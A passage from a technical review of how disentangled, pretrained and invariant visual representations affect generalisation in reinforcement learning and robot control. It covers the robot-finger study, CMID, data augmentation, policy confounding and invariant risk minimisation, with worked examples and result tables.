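| Factor prediction, colours new to the encoder | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Factor prediction, real photographs | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

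The weight penalty gives disentanglement a better chance to help. It is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the first layer's weights to the loss and so drives weights on unhelpful inputs towards zero. If colour has its own coordinate, the policy can drop that one input. The penalty improved transfer, especially to colours new to the policy, but policies with disentangled encoders showed no clear extra benefit. The penalty also lowered training reward, negligibly for reaching and significantly for pushing.

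Without the penalty, three measures of disentanglement had correlations of 0.12 to 0.24 with reward on colours new to the policy. But disentangled codes also tend to be more informative, meaning that a small network can recover the factors from them more accurately. To adjust for this, Träuble and colleagues estimated each encoder's expected reward from encoders with similar prediction accuracy and analysed only the difference between actual and expected reward. The correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.10. Disentanglement had also seemed to accompany faster learning early in training, but the same adjustment removed that link. The researchers conclude that disentanglement in itself does not seem useful for transfer in these tasks.

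The factor-prediction scores were much more useful. For each factor, a small network learns to predict the true value from the code, and the researchers measure its error on images with the change being studied. When the cube's colour was new to the encoder, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with the policies' reward, or 0.80 without the penalty. Predictions of the cube's position and rotation accounted for most of this correlation, which makes sense because a policy cannot reach a cube that its encoder puts in the wrong place.

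The score resembles the final task, as DARLA's disentanglement score did, so a high correlation is not very surprising. But the score is meant for selecting encoders, and the resemblance helps with that. Training a reaching policy takes about 1,000 times as much computation as training the small predictors, and training a pushing policy takes about ten times more than that. The changes in the scoring images do not have to match those in the final task exactly, since accuracy on real photographs also predicted reward on new simulated colours. The drawback is that the score requires a few labelled images from the new conditions.

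### Input noise and the real robot

Disentanglement does not make an encoder reliable on images unlike those it was trained on. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi's doctoral thesis, shows reconstructions in which a cube of an unfamiliar colour appears in a familiar colour and often at the wrong angle. Even encoders that separate all the factors perfectly on familiar images make these errors.

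Adding noise to the encoder's training images improved transfer to colours new to the encoder and to the real robot. The researchers combined fine noise in each pixel with smooth patches of light and dark, which roughly imitate uneven lighting. In earlier prediction experiments by Dittadi and colleagues, noise made no difference when the encoder had already been trained on the colours, so it seems to help by making the encoder itself more robust.

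Träuble and colleagues ran 960 reaching policies on the real robot with a red cube, and many succeeded without adjustment. Policies that coped with new colours in simulation also tended to do better on the robot. The researchers then picked 50 policies whose encoders had scored well on real photographs and tried them with green and blue cubes. About 80% placed the finger within 5 cm of the cube. Because these policies were selected, the result shows what good selection can achieve, not how a typical policy would do. For pushing, they report successful examples on the robot but no success rate.

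### Why the result differs from DARLA's

DARLA's transfer test broke a pairing between objects and wall colour. In the robot-finger study, the cube's colour was random in every episode, so it never predicted where the finger should go and relying on it wouldn't have helped the policy. The tests then introduced new colours, which is a diversity shift. Separate coordinates should matter most when two features are correlated in training but not in testing, and the study didn't test that case. Its negative result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit in the fruit rooms.

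DARLA's correlation of 0.6 between disentanglement and reward came from encoders with different values of β, with no adjustment for how much useful information each code kept. The robot-finger study made that adjustment, and its weaker correlations mostly disappeared. The same adjustment might have shrunk DARLA's correlation too.

A third explanation is that the policy is an ordinary neural network, which mixes all its inputs in the first layer and so has no built-in tendency to use coordinates separately. Dittadi and colleagues found some support for this when predicting factors, where disentanglement helped decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, much more than it helped neural networks. DARLA's correlation also came from Episodic Control agents, whose look-ups may be sensitive to how the code is arranged. But DARLA's gains with DQN and A3C came from ordinary networks,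 and the L1 penalty did not make disentanglement useful for the robot finger, so the policy network is probably only part of the explanation.

### Large pretrained encoders

Träuble and colleagues trained their encoders on images of the scene in which the robot would act. Many robotics researchers now start from a large network already trained on millions of photographs or videos from elsewhere. Far fewer colours and textures are new to such an encoder, although it has not been trained to separate them.

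In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 pre-trained encoders on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave. They froze each encoder and trained policies to imitate expert demonstrations, so these are not reinforcement learning results. They then changed the lighting or textures, or introduced as many as nine distracting objects. Encoders designed for robotics did well in familiar scenes, but the best of them ranked only seventh after the changes.

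Among vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, the best predictor of robustness was how well the network's attention outlined objects. Accuracy at classifying photographs did not predict robustness. In a small real-world test, a robot using an encoder that outlined objects well picked up a screwdriver in four of ten attempts, while a robot using an encoder designed for control never did.

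This rule may not hold generally. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine encoders in four simulated settings, again with imitation. The average correlation between segmentation ability and success was −0.04. But it was 0.53 in RoboCasa, a set of household tasks that the researchers single out for the large difference between its training and test scenes. The rule may therefore still hold when the scene changes.

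Dong and colleagues had more success with a proxy similar to the one in the robot-finger study. They trained simple predictors to recover the simulator's full state from the encoder's output, including the position, shape and material of objects, the robot's pose and the lighting. The predictors' score correlated with the policy's success rate at 0.75 on average. That estimate is rough because it comes from only nine encoders, but training on state prediction alongside the policy also raised the success rate for all five encoders they tried, for example from 68% to 74% for one vision transformer. An encoder scores higher if it captures the lighting, which a fully invariant encoder would discard. Evidently, an encoder can keep information about nuisance factors and still support good control.

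### When an encoder trained from scratch is better

Pretraining does not always help. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) tested it in agents that learn a world model, a simulator of their environment in which they can plan or practise. They used two leading algorithms, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on ten tasks. Agents with encoders trained from scratch generally learned at least as fast as those with frozen pretrained encoders, and performed better with new colours, sizes and arrangements of objects.

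Schneider and colleagues suspect that the pretrained encoders lacked information about reward. Agents with larger errors in predicting reward performed worse (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicting the next state mattered little. Most pretraining does not use reward, but a world-model agent depends on predicting it.

The tests also favoured training from scratch, because Schneider and colleagues varied the same properties in training as in testing, holding back 20% of the possible values or configurations for the test. An encoder trained on many colours can learn to ignore colour in general. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) examines the effect of changing something that stayed constant throughout training.

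They ran DreamerV3 with its usual encoder and with two pretrained ones: CLIP, which learned from images and captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. With unfamiliar objects in slightly different places, the usual encoder again did best. Then they replaced the light wooden table with a darker one. The agent with the usual encoder, trained from scratch, lost 106% of its score, which means it did worse than acting at random. An agent that used DINOv2 and fine-tuned only the last quarter of its layers lost 28%. In a driving simulator, the agent with the usual encoder lost 87% in severe weather and darkness, while an agent with frozen DINOv2 lost 33%.

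The pretrained features probably caused this difference. The pretrained networks were also much larger than the usual encoder, but size alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the same networks failed on the dark table and in the worst weather when Jones and colleagues fine-tuned every layer. Attention maps suggest that the fully fine-tuned encoder had come to use the table's texture as a cue. The exact percentages are uncertain, with only three training runs per encoder and two environments, but the drops in performance are large. The results also suggest a compromise between freezing an encoder and letting reward change all of it, a choice that had mixed effects in DARLA.

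### Robot policies under new light, backgrounds and cameras

Recent robot studies show that the type of visual change matters as much as its size. *VO-DP* (2025) reports good results for a camera-only robot policy under changing lights and varied background colours, and describes backgrounds as the greater challenge for methods that use colour images. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) compares seven pretrained encoders in two simulators and on a real arm. Separate features for each part of the image consistently worked better than a single summary of the whole image in networks that offer both, in familiar and changed scenes.

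Lighting can alter features that a task depends on. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) tests real robot policies under five lighting conditions, some of which tint the whole scene. All the methods did notably worse on two tasks in which the robot had to find particular blocks, because coloured light changed the blocks' appearance. An encoder that ignored colour would be unaffected by the tint, but it couldn't tell the blocks apart if they differed only in colour. In that case, the encoder would need to work out each block's true colour from the lighting in the rest of the scene.

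Success rates alone cannot show whether an encoder ignores a change or the policy compensates for it. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) measures this more directly by comparing the representations of a clean and an altered image of the same simulator state. It also fine-tunes DINOv2 together with the policy in every method that uses it, so the DINOv2 encoders are no longer frozen.

Moving the camera, unlike repainting the table, changes where every object appears in the image, and the policy needs those positions to guide the arm. The encoder would have to express positions relative to the robot, because simply ignoring the shift would discard useful information. Burns and colleagues trained separate policies for two camera angles, and Jones and colleagues changed textures, weather and light, so neither experiment tests whether pretrained encoders can do this.

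## Separating features that are correlated in the training data

The robot-finger study did not establish what happens when two features are correlated in the training data. Most disentanglement losses then have the wrong objective, because they push the coordinates of a representation towards statistical independence even though the features themselves are correlated.

Take a milder version of the fruit world, in which 95% of oranges are in blue rooms, 95% of apples are in red rooms, and the two fruits are equally common. The mutual information between fruit and colour is

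I(fruit; colour) = 1 − H(0.05) = 1 − 0.29 ≈ 0.71 bits

Here 1 bit is the uncertainty about the fruit before the agent sees the room, and H(0.05), the entropy of a 5% chance, is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. So if a code has one coordinate for the fruit and one for the colour, the two coordinates share 0.71 bits. An encoder can bring this to zero by dropping one of the features, which loses information, or by mixing them. For example, one coordinate can hold the colour of the room and the other can record whether the fruit matches it. These coordinates are independent, since mismatches are equally rare in blue and red rooms, and together they still determine the fruit. This mixed code therefore scores better than the code that separates fruit and colour under a loss that rewards independence and accurate reconstruction. But the policy has to combine both coordinates to recognise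 an orange, while the colour coordinate alone gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the pairing reverses, a policy that uses only the colour coordinate will be right 5% of the time.

### What autoencoders learn from correlated images

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a general version of this for models such as the β-VAE, whose prior treats the coordinates as independent. If the true factors are correlated, such a model can match the distribution of the training images only with an entangled code. With a disentangled code, it would generate oranges in red rooms as often as in blue ones, which doesn't match the training data.

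They then trained 4,260 models to see whether the methods' other biases overcome this problem. In each data set they tied two factors together by drawing their values from

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² )

where α puts the factors on the same scale and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The table shows how hard it was to separate pairs of factors in Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, when the researchers correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. The scores are averages over 180 models trained without supervision.

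| Entanglement score | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Median of the other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

When size and angle were strongly correlated, one coordinate typically encoded their usual combination and another encoded departures from it, much like the mixed code in the fruit example. The effect was smaller in two other data sets, where the strongest correlation gave scores of 0.17 and 0.20, compared with medians of 0.13 and 0.16. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all the factors, did not reveal the problem.

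An entangled representation can still hold the information needed to separate the factors. Träuble and colleagues examined one model closely and found that it could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and that it placed them sensibly among the familiar ones. A linear regression from the two mixed coordinates to the true factors, fitted with 100 labelled images, cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the second strongest.

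Ada-GVAE, the image-pair method from the robot-finger study, often separated the factors perfectly. The two images in a pair differed in one factor but still followed the correlation, so an object's size changed only slightly when the angle stayed fixed. Even these small changes provided a training signal that the factors could vary separately.

### TED: using the order of frames

An agent receives its images in order, and TED (temporal disentanglement) uses that order as a training signal. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a classifier alongside the policy to tell whether one observation directly follows another. Some of the false pairs come from different episodes, so the encoder has to represent things that stay fixed within an episode, such as colours. Others come from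 the wrong moments of the same episode, which forces it to represent things that move. The classifier's score for a pair with codes z and z′ is

y = c + Σᵢ [ |k₁ᵢzᵢ + k₂ᵢz′ᵢ + bᵢ| − (k̄ᵢzᵢ + b̄ᵢ)² ]

where all the other letters are learned constants. The formula compares each coordinate only with its own later value. The classifier therefore works best when every coordinate holds something whose course over time is predictable on its own.

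The researchers added TED to RAD and SVEA, two algorithms that train on altered copies of the agent's images, and tested the agents on unfamiliar colours. TED improved generalisation on every task, though on some tasks the return still dropped at first and then recovered with further training. With RAD, TED also raised the disentanglement score from 0.88 to 0.99 on cartpole swing-up, a task in which the agent swings up a hanging pole and balances it. But the score did not reliably predict which method would transfer better. The SVEA comparison on the same task included CURL, which trains the encoder to give similar codes to two altered copies of an image. CURL scored 0.92 and TED scored 0.64, yet TED recovered faster.

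These tests are diversity shifts. The theory behind TED's classifier assumes independent factors, but Dunion and colleagues acknowledge that a learning agent's observations generally violate this assumption, which led to their next method.

### CMID: independence once the past is known

CMID (conditional mutual information for disentanglement) replaces mutual information with its conditional form, which measures how much X reveals about Y when Z is already known:

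I(X; Y | Z) = E[ log ( p(x,y|z) / (p(x|z) p(y|z)) ) ]

In the fruit world, the fruit stays the same throughout an episode. Once the agent knows the fruit in the previous frame, the room colour adds no information about the current fruit. The shared information therefore falls from 0.71 bits to zero, and the correct code no longer incurs a penalty.

For each coordinate zⁿ of the code, CMID conditions on cⁿ = (zⁿₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), the coordinate's previous value and the agent's last action, and penalises the information that zⁿ shares with the other coordinates. Conditioning on the action alone would not work, because the policy chose that action based on several features. If the agent braked and one feature gave no reason to brake, another probably did, so knowing the action creates a new dependence between the features. Conditioning on the coordinate's previous value as well blocks that dependence.

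CMID assumes that past feature values and actions account for any correlation between two features. In theory this requires the full history of the episode, but Dunion and colleagues use only the latest step because longer histories slowed learning. The assumption fails if one feature directly determines another at the same moment, as happens with position and velocity in a stack of frames. To avoid this, CMID encodes each frame separately and then combines the codes.

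Conditional mutual information is hard to calculate for a code with 56 coordinates, so CMID trains a second network, the discriminator, to detect it. For each real sample (z, cⁿ), CMID finds the five samples in the batch with the most similar cⁿ. It keeps zⁿ and takes all the other coordinates from one of these neighbours. In the resulting sample z̃ⁿ, the coordinate zⁿ has no connection to the others beyond what cⁿ explains. If d is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample is real, the two networks have these objectives:

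discriminator: maximise (1/N) Σₙ [ log d(z, cⁿ) + log(1 − d(z̃ⁿ, cⁿ)) ]

encoder: maximise (α/N) Σₙ log(1 − d(z, cⁿ))

Here N is the number of coordinates, and α weights this objective against the reinforcement learning loss. When the discriminator performs no better than chance, real and recombined samples have the same distribution, and the conditional mutual information is zero.

The CMID objective doesn't rule out every wrong code. If a coordinate never changes during an episode, its previous value determines its current one, so the penalty is zero whatever the coordinate represents. The mixed code of "room colour" and "match" would therefore satisfy the objective as well as the correct code. The penalty applies when two coordinates both encode something that changes, such as the angle of a pole, because each then helps to predict the other's new value. For features that stay fixed, conditioning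 removes the pressure towards a mixed code, but the rest of the training determines which code is learned.

### CMID's results when colours swap

The experiments use the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the return runs from 0 to 1,000. Each task has two versions of the robot's body (for example, with poles of different lengths), and each needs a different policy. In training, body A is blue in 95% of its episodes and body B is green in 95% of its episodes. At test, the researchers either reverse these proportions or make both colours equally likely for each body. The table shows average returns over five runs before any further training. Both TED and CMID are additions to SVEA here.

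| Task | Reversed: SVEA | Reversed: TED | Reversed: CMID | Uncorrelated: SVEA | Uncorrelated: TED | Uncorrelated: CMID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole swing-up | 233 | 577 | 746 | 372 | 667 | 879 |
| Walker, walking | 461 | 543 | 794 | 652 | 561 | 815 |
| Finger, spinning | 634 | 755 | 940 | 680 | 821 | 953 |
| Hopper, standing | 686 | 624 | 826 | 527 | 643 | 816 |

Dunion and colleagues report an average gain of 77% for CMID over SVEA. This is the mean of eight percentage gains, which range from 20% to 220% and have a median of about 52%. Cartpole raises the mean because SVEA did so badly there. The smallest gain, on the hopper with reversed colours, could be due to chance, since SVEA's mean return of 686 has a standard error of 171. CMID still has the highest return in every comparison under a true correlation shift.

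The conditioning seems to matter, since a version that penalised ordinary mutual information did worse on cartpole in both training and testing. But CMID also raised returns before the colours changed, partly because SVEA had learned the rare combinations badly. The reversed test makes those combinations common, so the 5% of exceptions remain important. CMID coped with stronger correlations on cartpole until they reached 99%. At that level its performance fell, but it still beat SVEA. A later section uses the game CoinRun to discuss perfect correlation.

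CMID also helped with unfamiliar colours. On cartpole, it averaged 692 across 216 colours, while SVEA averaged 220. Its main practical drawback is a 67% longer run time. Dunion and colleagues have not tested it on correlations involving background videos or camera angles, which may require a longer history.

### Data augmentation: building in the invariance by hand

Data augmentation is a simpler way to break a correlation. A program alters the training images in ways that should not affect the right action, such as shifting or cropping them, changing their colours or blending in unrelated photographs. If the program recolours the fruit rooms at random, the colour no longer predicts the fruit, so the two have zero mutual information in the images the encoder receives.

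Strong alterations can make learning unstable, which is the problem that *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) addresses with SVEA. SVEA learns the value Q of each action from original and altered images together:

L = ½ (Q(o,a) − y)² + ½ (Q(aug(o),a) − y)²

SVEA calculates the target y, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next observation, from the unaltered next image. It trains the value estimates for both the original and altered versions of the current image toward this same target. The policy loss uses only original images.

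When a test used random colours, SVEA with a random filter that changes colours averaged 760 on the walking task and 837 on cartpole. DrQ, which only shifts the images, averaged 520 and 586. Yet SVEA scored 233 on cartpole in the CMID experiment, where the test swapped familiar colours. The cartpole scores aren't directly comparable, because the CMID version has two kinds of pole, but they show that training on altered images is not enough if the alterations leave the misleading correlation in place.

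As with any invariance, the designer has to know which features are irrelevant. For example, random recolouring would ruin the training of a robot that has to pick out the red block.

### ALDA: mapping unfamiliar values to familiar ones

Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, set out to achieve this kind of transfer without altered images. Their method, ALDA (associative latent disentanglement), trains an autoencoder alongside the policy. Its code has 12 coordinates, each with its own list of 12 stored values. If the encoder outputs fⱼ for coordinate j, ALDA passes on a weighted average of that coordinate's stored values vⱼₖ:

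zⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ vⱼₖ, with wⱼₖ ∝ exp( −β |fⱼ − vⱼₖ| )

In the main experiments β is 100, so almost all the weight goes to the nearest stored value. Suppose the stored values for background brightness lie between −1 and 1, and a very bright new background produces an output of 3. ALDA replaces the 3 with 1 and does not change the coordinates for the robot's joints. If the code mixed brightness with joint positions, the same correction would distort the positions. Batra and Sukhatme describe this step as associative memory, because it retrieves the stored pattern closest to the input.

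ALDA was trained on four DeepMind Control tasks and tested with extreme colours, then with a shaking camera and a video in the background. It did better than DARLA and two other methods that used no data augmentation. SVEA, which was trained on images with photographs blended in, matched or beat ALDA. But when SVEA's only augmentation was a mild change of colours, ALDA did better with extreme colours and equally well in the video test. Every method's performance dropped severely in the video test.

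ALDA's transfer may not depend on retrieving a single stored value. Lowering β to 1 makes ALDA blend all the stored values of a coordinate, yet this barely affected generalisation on the walker. A blend still lies within the range of the stored values, so keeping each coordinate in that range might explain much of the benefit. The researchers assessed disentanglement only visually, by changing one coordinate at a time and looking at the reconstructed images. The tests used new colours and backgrounds, so they don't show whether ALDA can separate correlated features.

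### Is augmentation a form of disentanglement?

Batra and Sukhatme also argue that augmentation is a weak form of disentanglement. Augmentation is meant to make the value function Q ignore every irrelevant factor. Their theorem is that if Q does so, no coordinate of its code can combine a relevant factor with an irrelevant one, because a change in the irrelevant factor would alter Q.

Q can be invariant to an irrelevant factor even when the encoder is entangled, because Q can combine coordinates. Let s be a relevant factor and n an irrelevant one, and suppose the encoder returns (s + n, s − n). Both coordinates mix the two factors, but a Q that depends only on their sum, 2s, is unaffected by n. SVEA's loss constrains the output of Q, so an entangled code like this one can satisfy it.

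The theorem also assumes that all the factors are independent, which excludes the correlated case. A code that has discarded n qualifies as weakly disentangled under the theorem, although this is more usually called invariance. Augmentation is better described as training value estimates to be invariant, whether or not the code behind them separates the factors. The stronger objection in the same paper is practical. Augmentation has to generate every kind of variation that the agent may meet.

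### Correlations that a policy creates

An agent's own behaviour can create correlations in its training data, and changing how the environment looks cannot remove them. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In one of the paper's mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must later reach the goal of that colour. While the agent moves at random, its position is unrelated to the signal. Once it has learned to take the upper path for one colour and the lower path for the other, it can infer the colour from its position and no longer needs to remember the signal. If it relies on its position and ice then pushes it onto the other path, it can no longer tell which goal is correct.

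Formally, a representation Φ is confounded by a policy π if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch occurs for the next state. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent arrives in the usual way. On the right, "do" means placing the agent there regardless of how it would normally arrive. An agent that follows its trained policy to the green goal always gets +1, but an agent placed there may get +1 or −1, depending on the signal. As in the fruit rooms, a disentangled code would not be enough, because the policy could earn full reward without reading the signal.

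More varied experience helps. PPO, which learns only from the current policy's episodes, at first improved in the altered mazes and then got worse as it settled on one route. DQN, which also learns from older episodes, kept performing well when it stored the last 100,000 steps. With only 10,000 stored steps, it failed in the icy maze too, unless it continued to take random actions 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in that maze, but was not enough in the corridor with the key and the door.

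Suau's later paper explains why training on the advantage helps in that corridor. Suppose an agent is near the door and its representation contains only its position. Under a random policy, it has the key 83% of the times it gets there, and the average value of that position is about 0.695. Moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. An update based on Q is therefore large when the agent has the key and zero when it doesn't, so the policy learns nothing from the failure. The advantage is 1 − 0.695 = 0.305 with the key and 0 − 0.695 = −0.695 without it, so an update based on the advantage discourages moving right without the key.

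This contrast grows as the policy improves. When the agent picks the best action 90% of the time, it almost always has the key near the door, and the two advantages become 0.006 and −0.994. Suau proves the general relationship:

A(s,a) = (1 − P(s,a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s,a) − Q̃)

P is the probability of this state and action among all those that have the same representation, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. Common cases therefore get small updates and rare ones get large updates. The exact gradient is the same with either method, but training uses estimates from limited batches, which may contain no rare cases.

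Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages within each batch, which removes this effect and may explain why PPO failed in the earlier experiments. Suau confirmed that the rescaling hurt performance in the altered corridor. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q in two of the three environments. All three are small grids, and Suau draws no conclusions about complex tasks.

Another agent's behaviour can have a similar effect. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learner studies recordings of an expert playing an Atari game, with the opponent's position hidden. The expert chose its shots based on where the opponent was, so shots to the centre appear more effective than they are. Adding these recordings made DQN learn less well, and no separation of the visible features could recover the opponent's position.

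### Recent work on vision and robot policies

Some new methods still aim for independent coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *DR2*, a 2026 conference paper, compare two altered copies of each image and push the correlation between different coordinates towards zero. Their penalty includes

λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between coordinate i of one copy and coordinate j of the other. If two coordinates correctly encoded the fruit and the room as +1 or −1, their correlation would be 0.9 in the 95% example, and the correct code would incur a penalty of 1.62λ. DR2 also learns a weight for each coordinate, so that the policy can rely less on harmful ones.

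Sun and colleagues give a good reason for those weights. They took trained agents from three earlier methods and set random parts of their codes to zero. The return went up in many cases, which suggests that the policies had been using information that lowered their performance. DR2 reached a mean score of 0.739 on 26 Atari games, compared with 0.703 for the best earlier method in the comparison, on a scale where 1 is human performance. This shows better learning on familiar games but doesn't test what happens when a correlation changes.

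*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) attributes much of the feature mixing in image classifiers to the layer that averages features over the whole image. After training, it replaces that layer with an attention mechanism that can select the relevant features, so the rest of the network doesn't have to learn a disentangled representation from the start.

Similar problems affect vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. A robot may ignore the instruction and perform the task that usually accompanied a camera view in training. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains a model to predict a compact description of the future while suppressing visual factors such as the viewpoint. The model's internal representations reflected the course of the task more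 than the appearance of the scene. The experiments included a physical robot.

More data is an alternative, but *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that it helps only if it adds the relevant variation. Removing a misleading camera can also improve generalisation, but it discards information that other tasks may need. As a compromise, AC-VLA, a method the paper describes, removes the wrist camera's images only while the gripper is closed.

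## Invariant causal prediction: using several training environments

Training data from more than one environment can expose a misleading correlation if the learner knows which environment each example came from. Suppose that room colour matches the fruit 80% of the time in one set of training rooms and 90% in another. The link between colour and reward differs between the two sets, but picking up an orange earns +1 in both. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that the common practice of shuffling all the data together destroys the information about how the environments differ.

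The principle comes from the study of causation. The mechanism by which direct causes produce an effect stays the same when other parts of the world change, but a correlation that arises in some other way may not.

### A linear example

Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and X₂ an effect of Y:

Y = X₁ + N, X₂ = Y + M

X₁ and the noise N each have variance 1, so Y has variance 2. The variance v of the noise M is 0.5 in environment A and 2 in environment B. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives the coefficient Cov(X₂,Y)/Var(X₂) = 2/(2 + v), which is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both.

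| Variables used to predict Y | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Mean squared error in A | Mean squared error in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Adding X₂ improves the prediction in both environments, so ordinary training on the pooled data will use it. The best pooled rule is 0.56X₁ + 0.44X₂, with errors of 0.41 in A and 0.70 in B. In a new environment with v = 10, its error rises to 2.28, while the error of the rule based on X₁ stays at 1. The pooled rule still predicts better whenever v is below 3.5, so invariance helps only if the new environment differs enough from the training ones.

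### Testing every set of possible causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the principle into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). For each subset S of the candidate variables, ICP tests the hypothesis that

Y = Σₖ∈S γₖXₖ + ε

holds in every environment with the same coefficients γ and the same distribution of the noise ε, which must be independent of the variables in S. ICP keeps every subset that the data do not reject and returns the variables that all of these subsets share. The true set of direct causes will pass with high probability, so the result is unlikely to include anything else.

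In the example, {X₂} and {X₁, X₂} fail because their coefficients change, and {X₁} passes. But the empty set passes too, because Y has the same distribution in A and B. The two passing sets have no variable in common, so ICP returns no causes. Adding a third environment in which X₁ has variance 4 and Y has variance 5 rules out the empty set and leaves {X₁}. The environments therefore have to vary the true causes as well as the spurious features.

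ICP does not require knowing which variables changed in each environment, and its guarantee holds even if someone groups the data into environments incorrectly. However, it assumes that no environment changes how Y arises from its causes, and the main version also assumes that no hidden variable confounds this relation. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable and exceeds a million at twenty variables, so ICP cannot search over the pixels of an image.

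### Invariant Risk Minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with a learned representation Φ. Their method, Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), looks for a representation on which the same final classifier w is the best choice in every training environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Each constraint is an optimisation problem in itself, so the practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction directly, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

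minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rₑ(wΦ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. In the linear example, take the prediction aX₁ + bX₂ and half the squared error as the loss. The derivative is then

a² + 2ab + (2 + v)b² − a − 2b

Its values in A and B differ by 1.5b², so both can be zero only if b = 0. That leaves a = 1, which is the causal rule, or a = 0, which predicts nothing. The loss term rules out a = 0.

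To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green. They labelled each digit by whether it was below 5, then flipped 25% of the labels. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
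| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Because of the flipped labels, no rule based on the digit alone can exceed 75% accuracy. IRM came fairly close to this limit, although the researchers did not specify that colour was irrelevant. But the comparison favoured IRM because they chose its settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues found that IRMv1 with randomly chosen settings still clearly beat ordinary training on this task. However, selecting the IRMv1 model with the lowest training objective would have given a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

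### From the causes of reward to a state abstraction

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) brought these ideas to reinforcement learning. Its environments are Block MDPs that share hidden states, dynamics and rewards but produce different observations. The agent trains in a few of them and has to act in all of them.

An agent needs more than the direct causes of reward, because it is trying to maximise return. In CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. To predict later rewards, the agent also needs both velocities, because they determine the next position and angle. The velocities are causal ancestors of the reward, meaning they influence it through other variables.

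The paper's main theorem states that keeping all the ancestors of reward, including its direct causes, and dropping everything else gives a valid state abstraction in every environment of the family. "Valid" means that observations with the same representation give the same reward and lead to each possible next representation with the same probability. This makes the abstraction a bisimulation. The proof has three steps:

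- The reward depends only on variables in the set.
- The set contains the causes of all its members, so its current values and the action determine the probabilities of its next values.
- The environments differ only in variables outside the set, so these relations are the same in all of them.

The theorem assumes that variables influence each other only from one time step to the next, and that each environment alters a single variable that is not an ancestor of reward. This last condition is hard to reconcile with ICP, which in the linear example could identify X₁ only after an environment had changed it. Varying the agent's starting position might satisfy both, because it would change how often each value of the causes occurs without changing the dynamics.

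When the variables are already known, the algorithm finds the ancestors by working backwards:

1. Use ICP to find the direct causes of reward, and add them to the set.
2. For each new variable, use ICP to find which variables at the previous step cause it.
3. Repeat until no new variables appear.

In CartPole, the first step should find position and angle, and the second should add the velocities. A variable for the background colour would never enter the set. Because each use of ICP can make a mistake, Zhang and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of variables. With 20 variables and an overall rate of 5%, each use gets 0.25%. Like ICP, the algorithm has a running time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. It handles only linear relations.

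### A version for images

For images, Zhang and colleagues train two encoders. The first, φ, is shared by all the environments and should capture the state. The second, ψ, is specific to each environment and captures the rest. Each code has its own model to predict its next value, and a decoder combines the two predictions into the next image. The loss is

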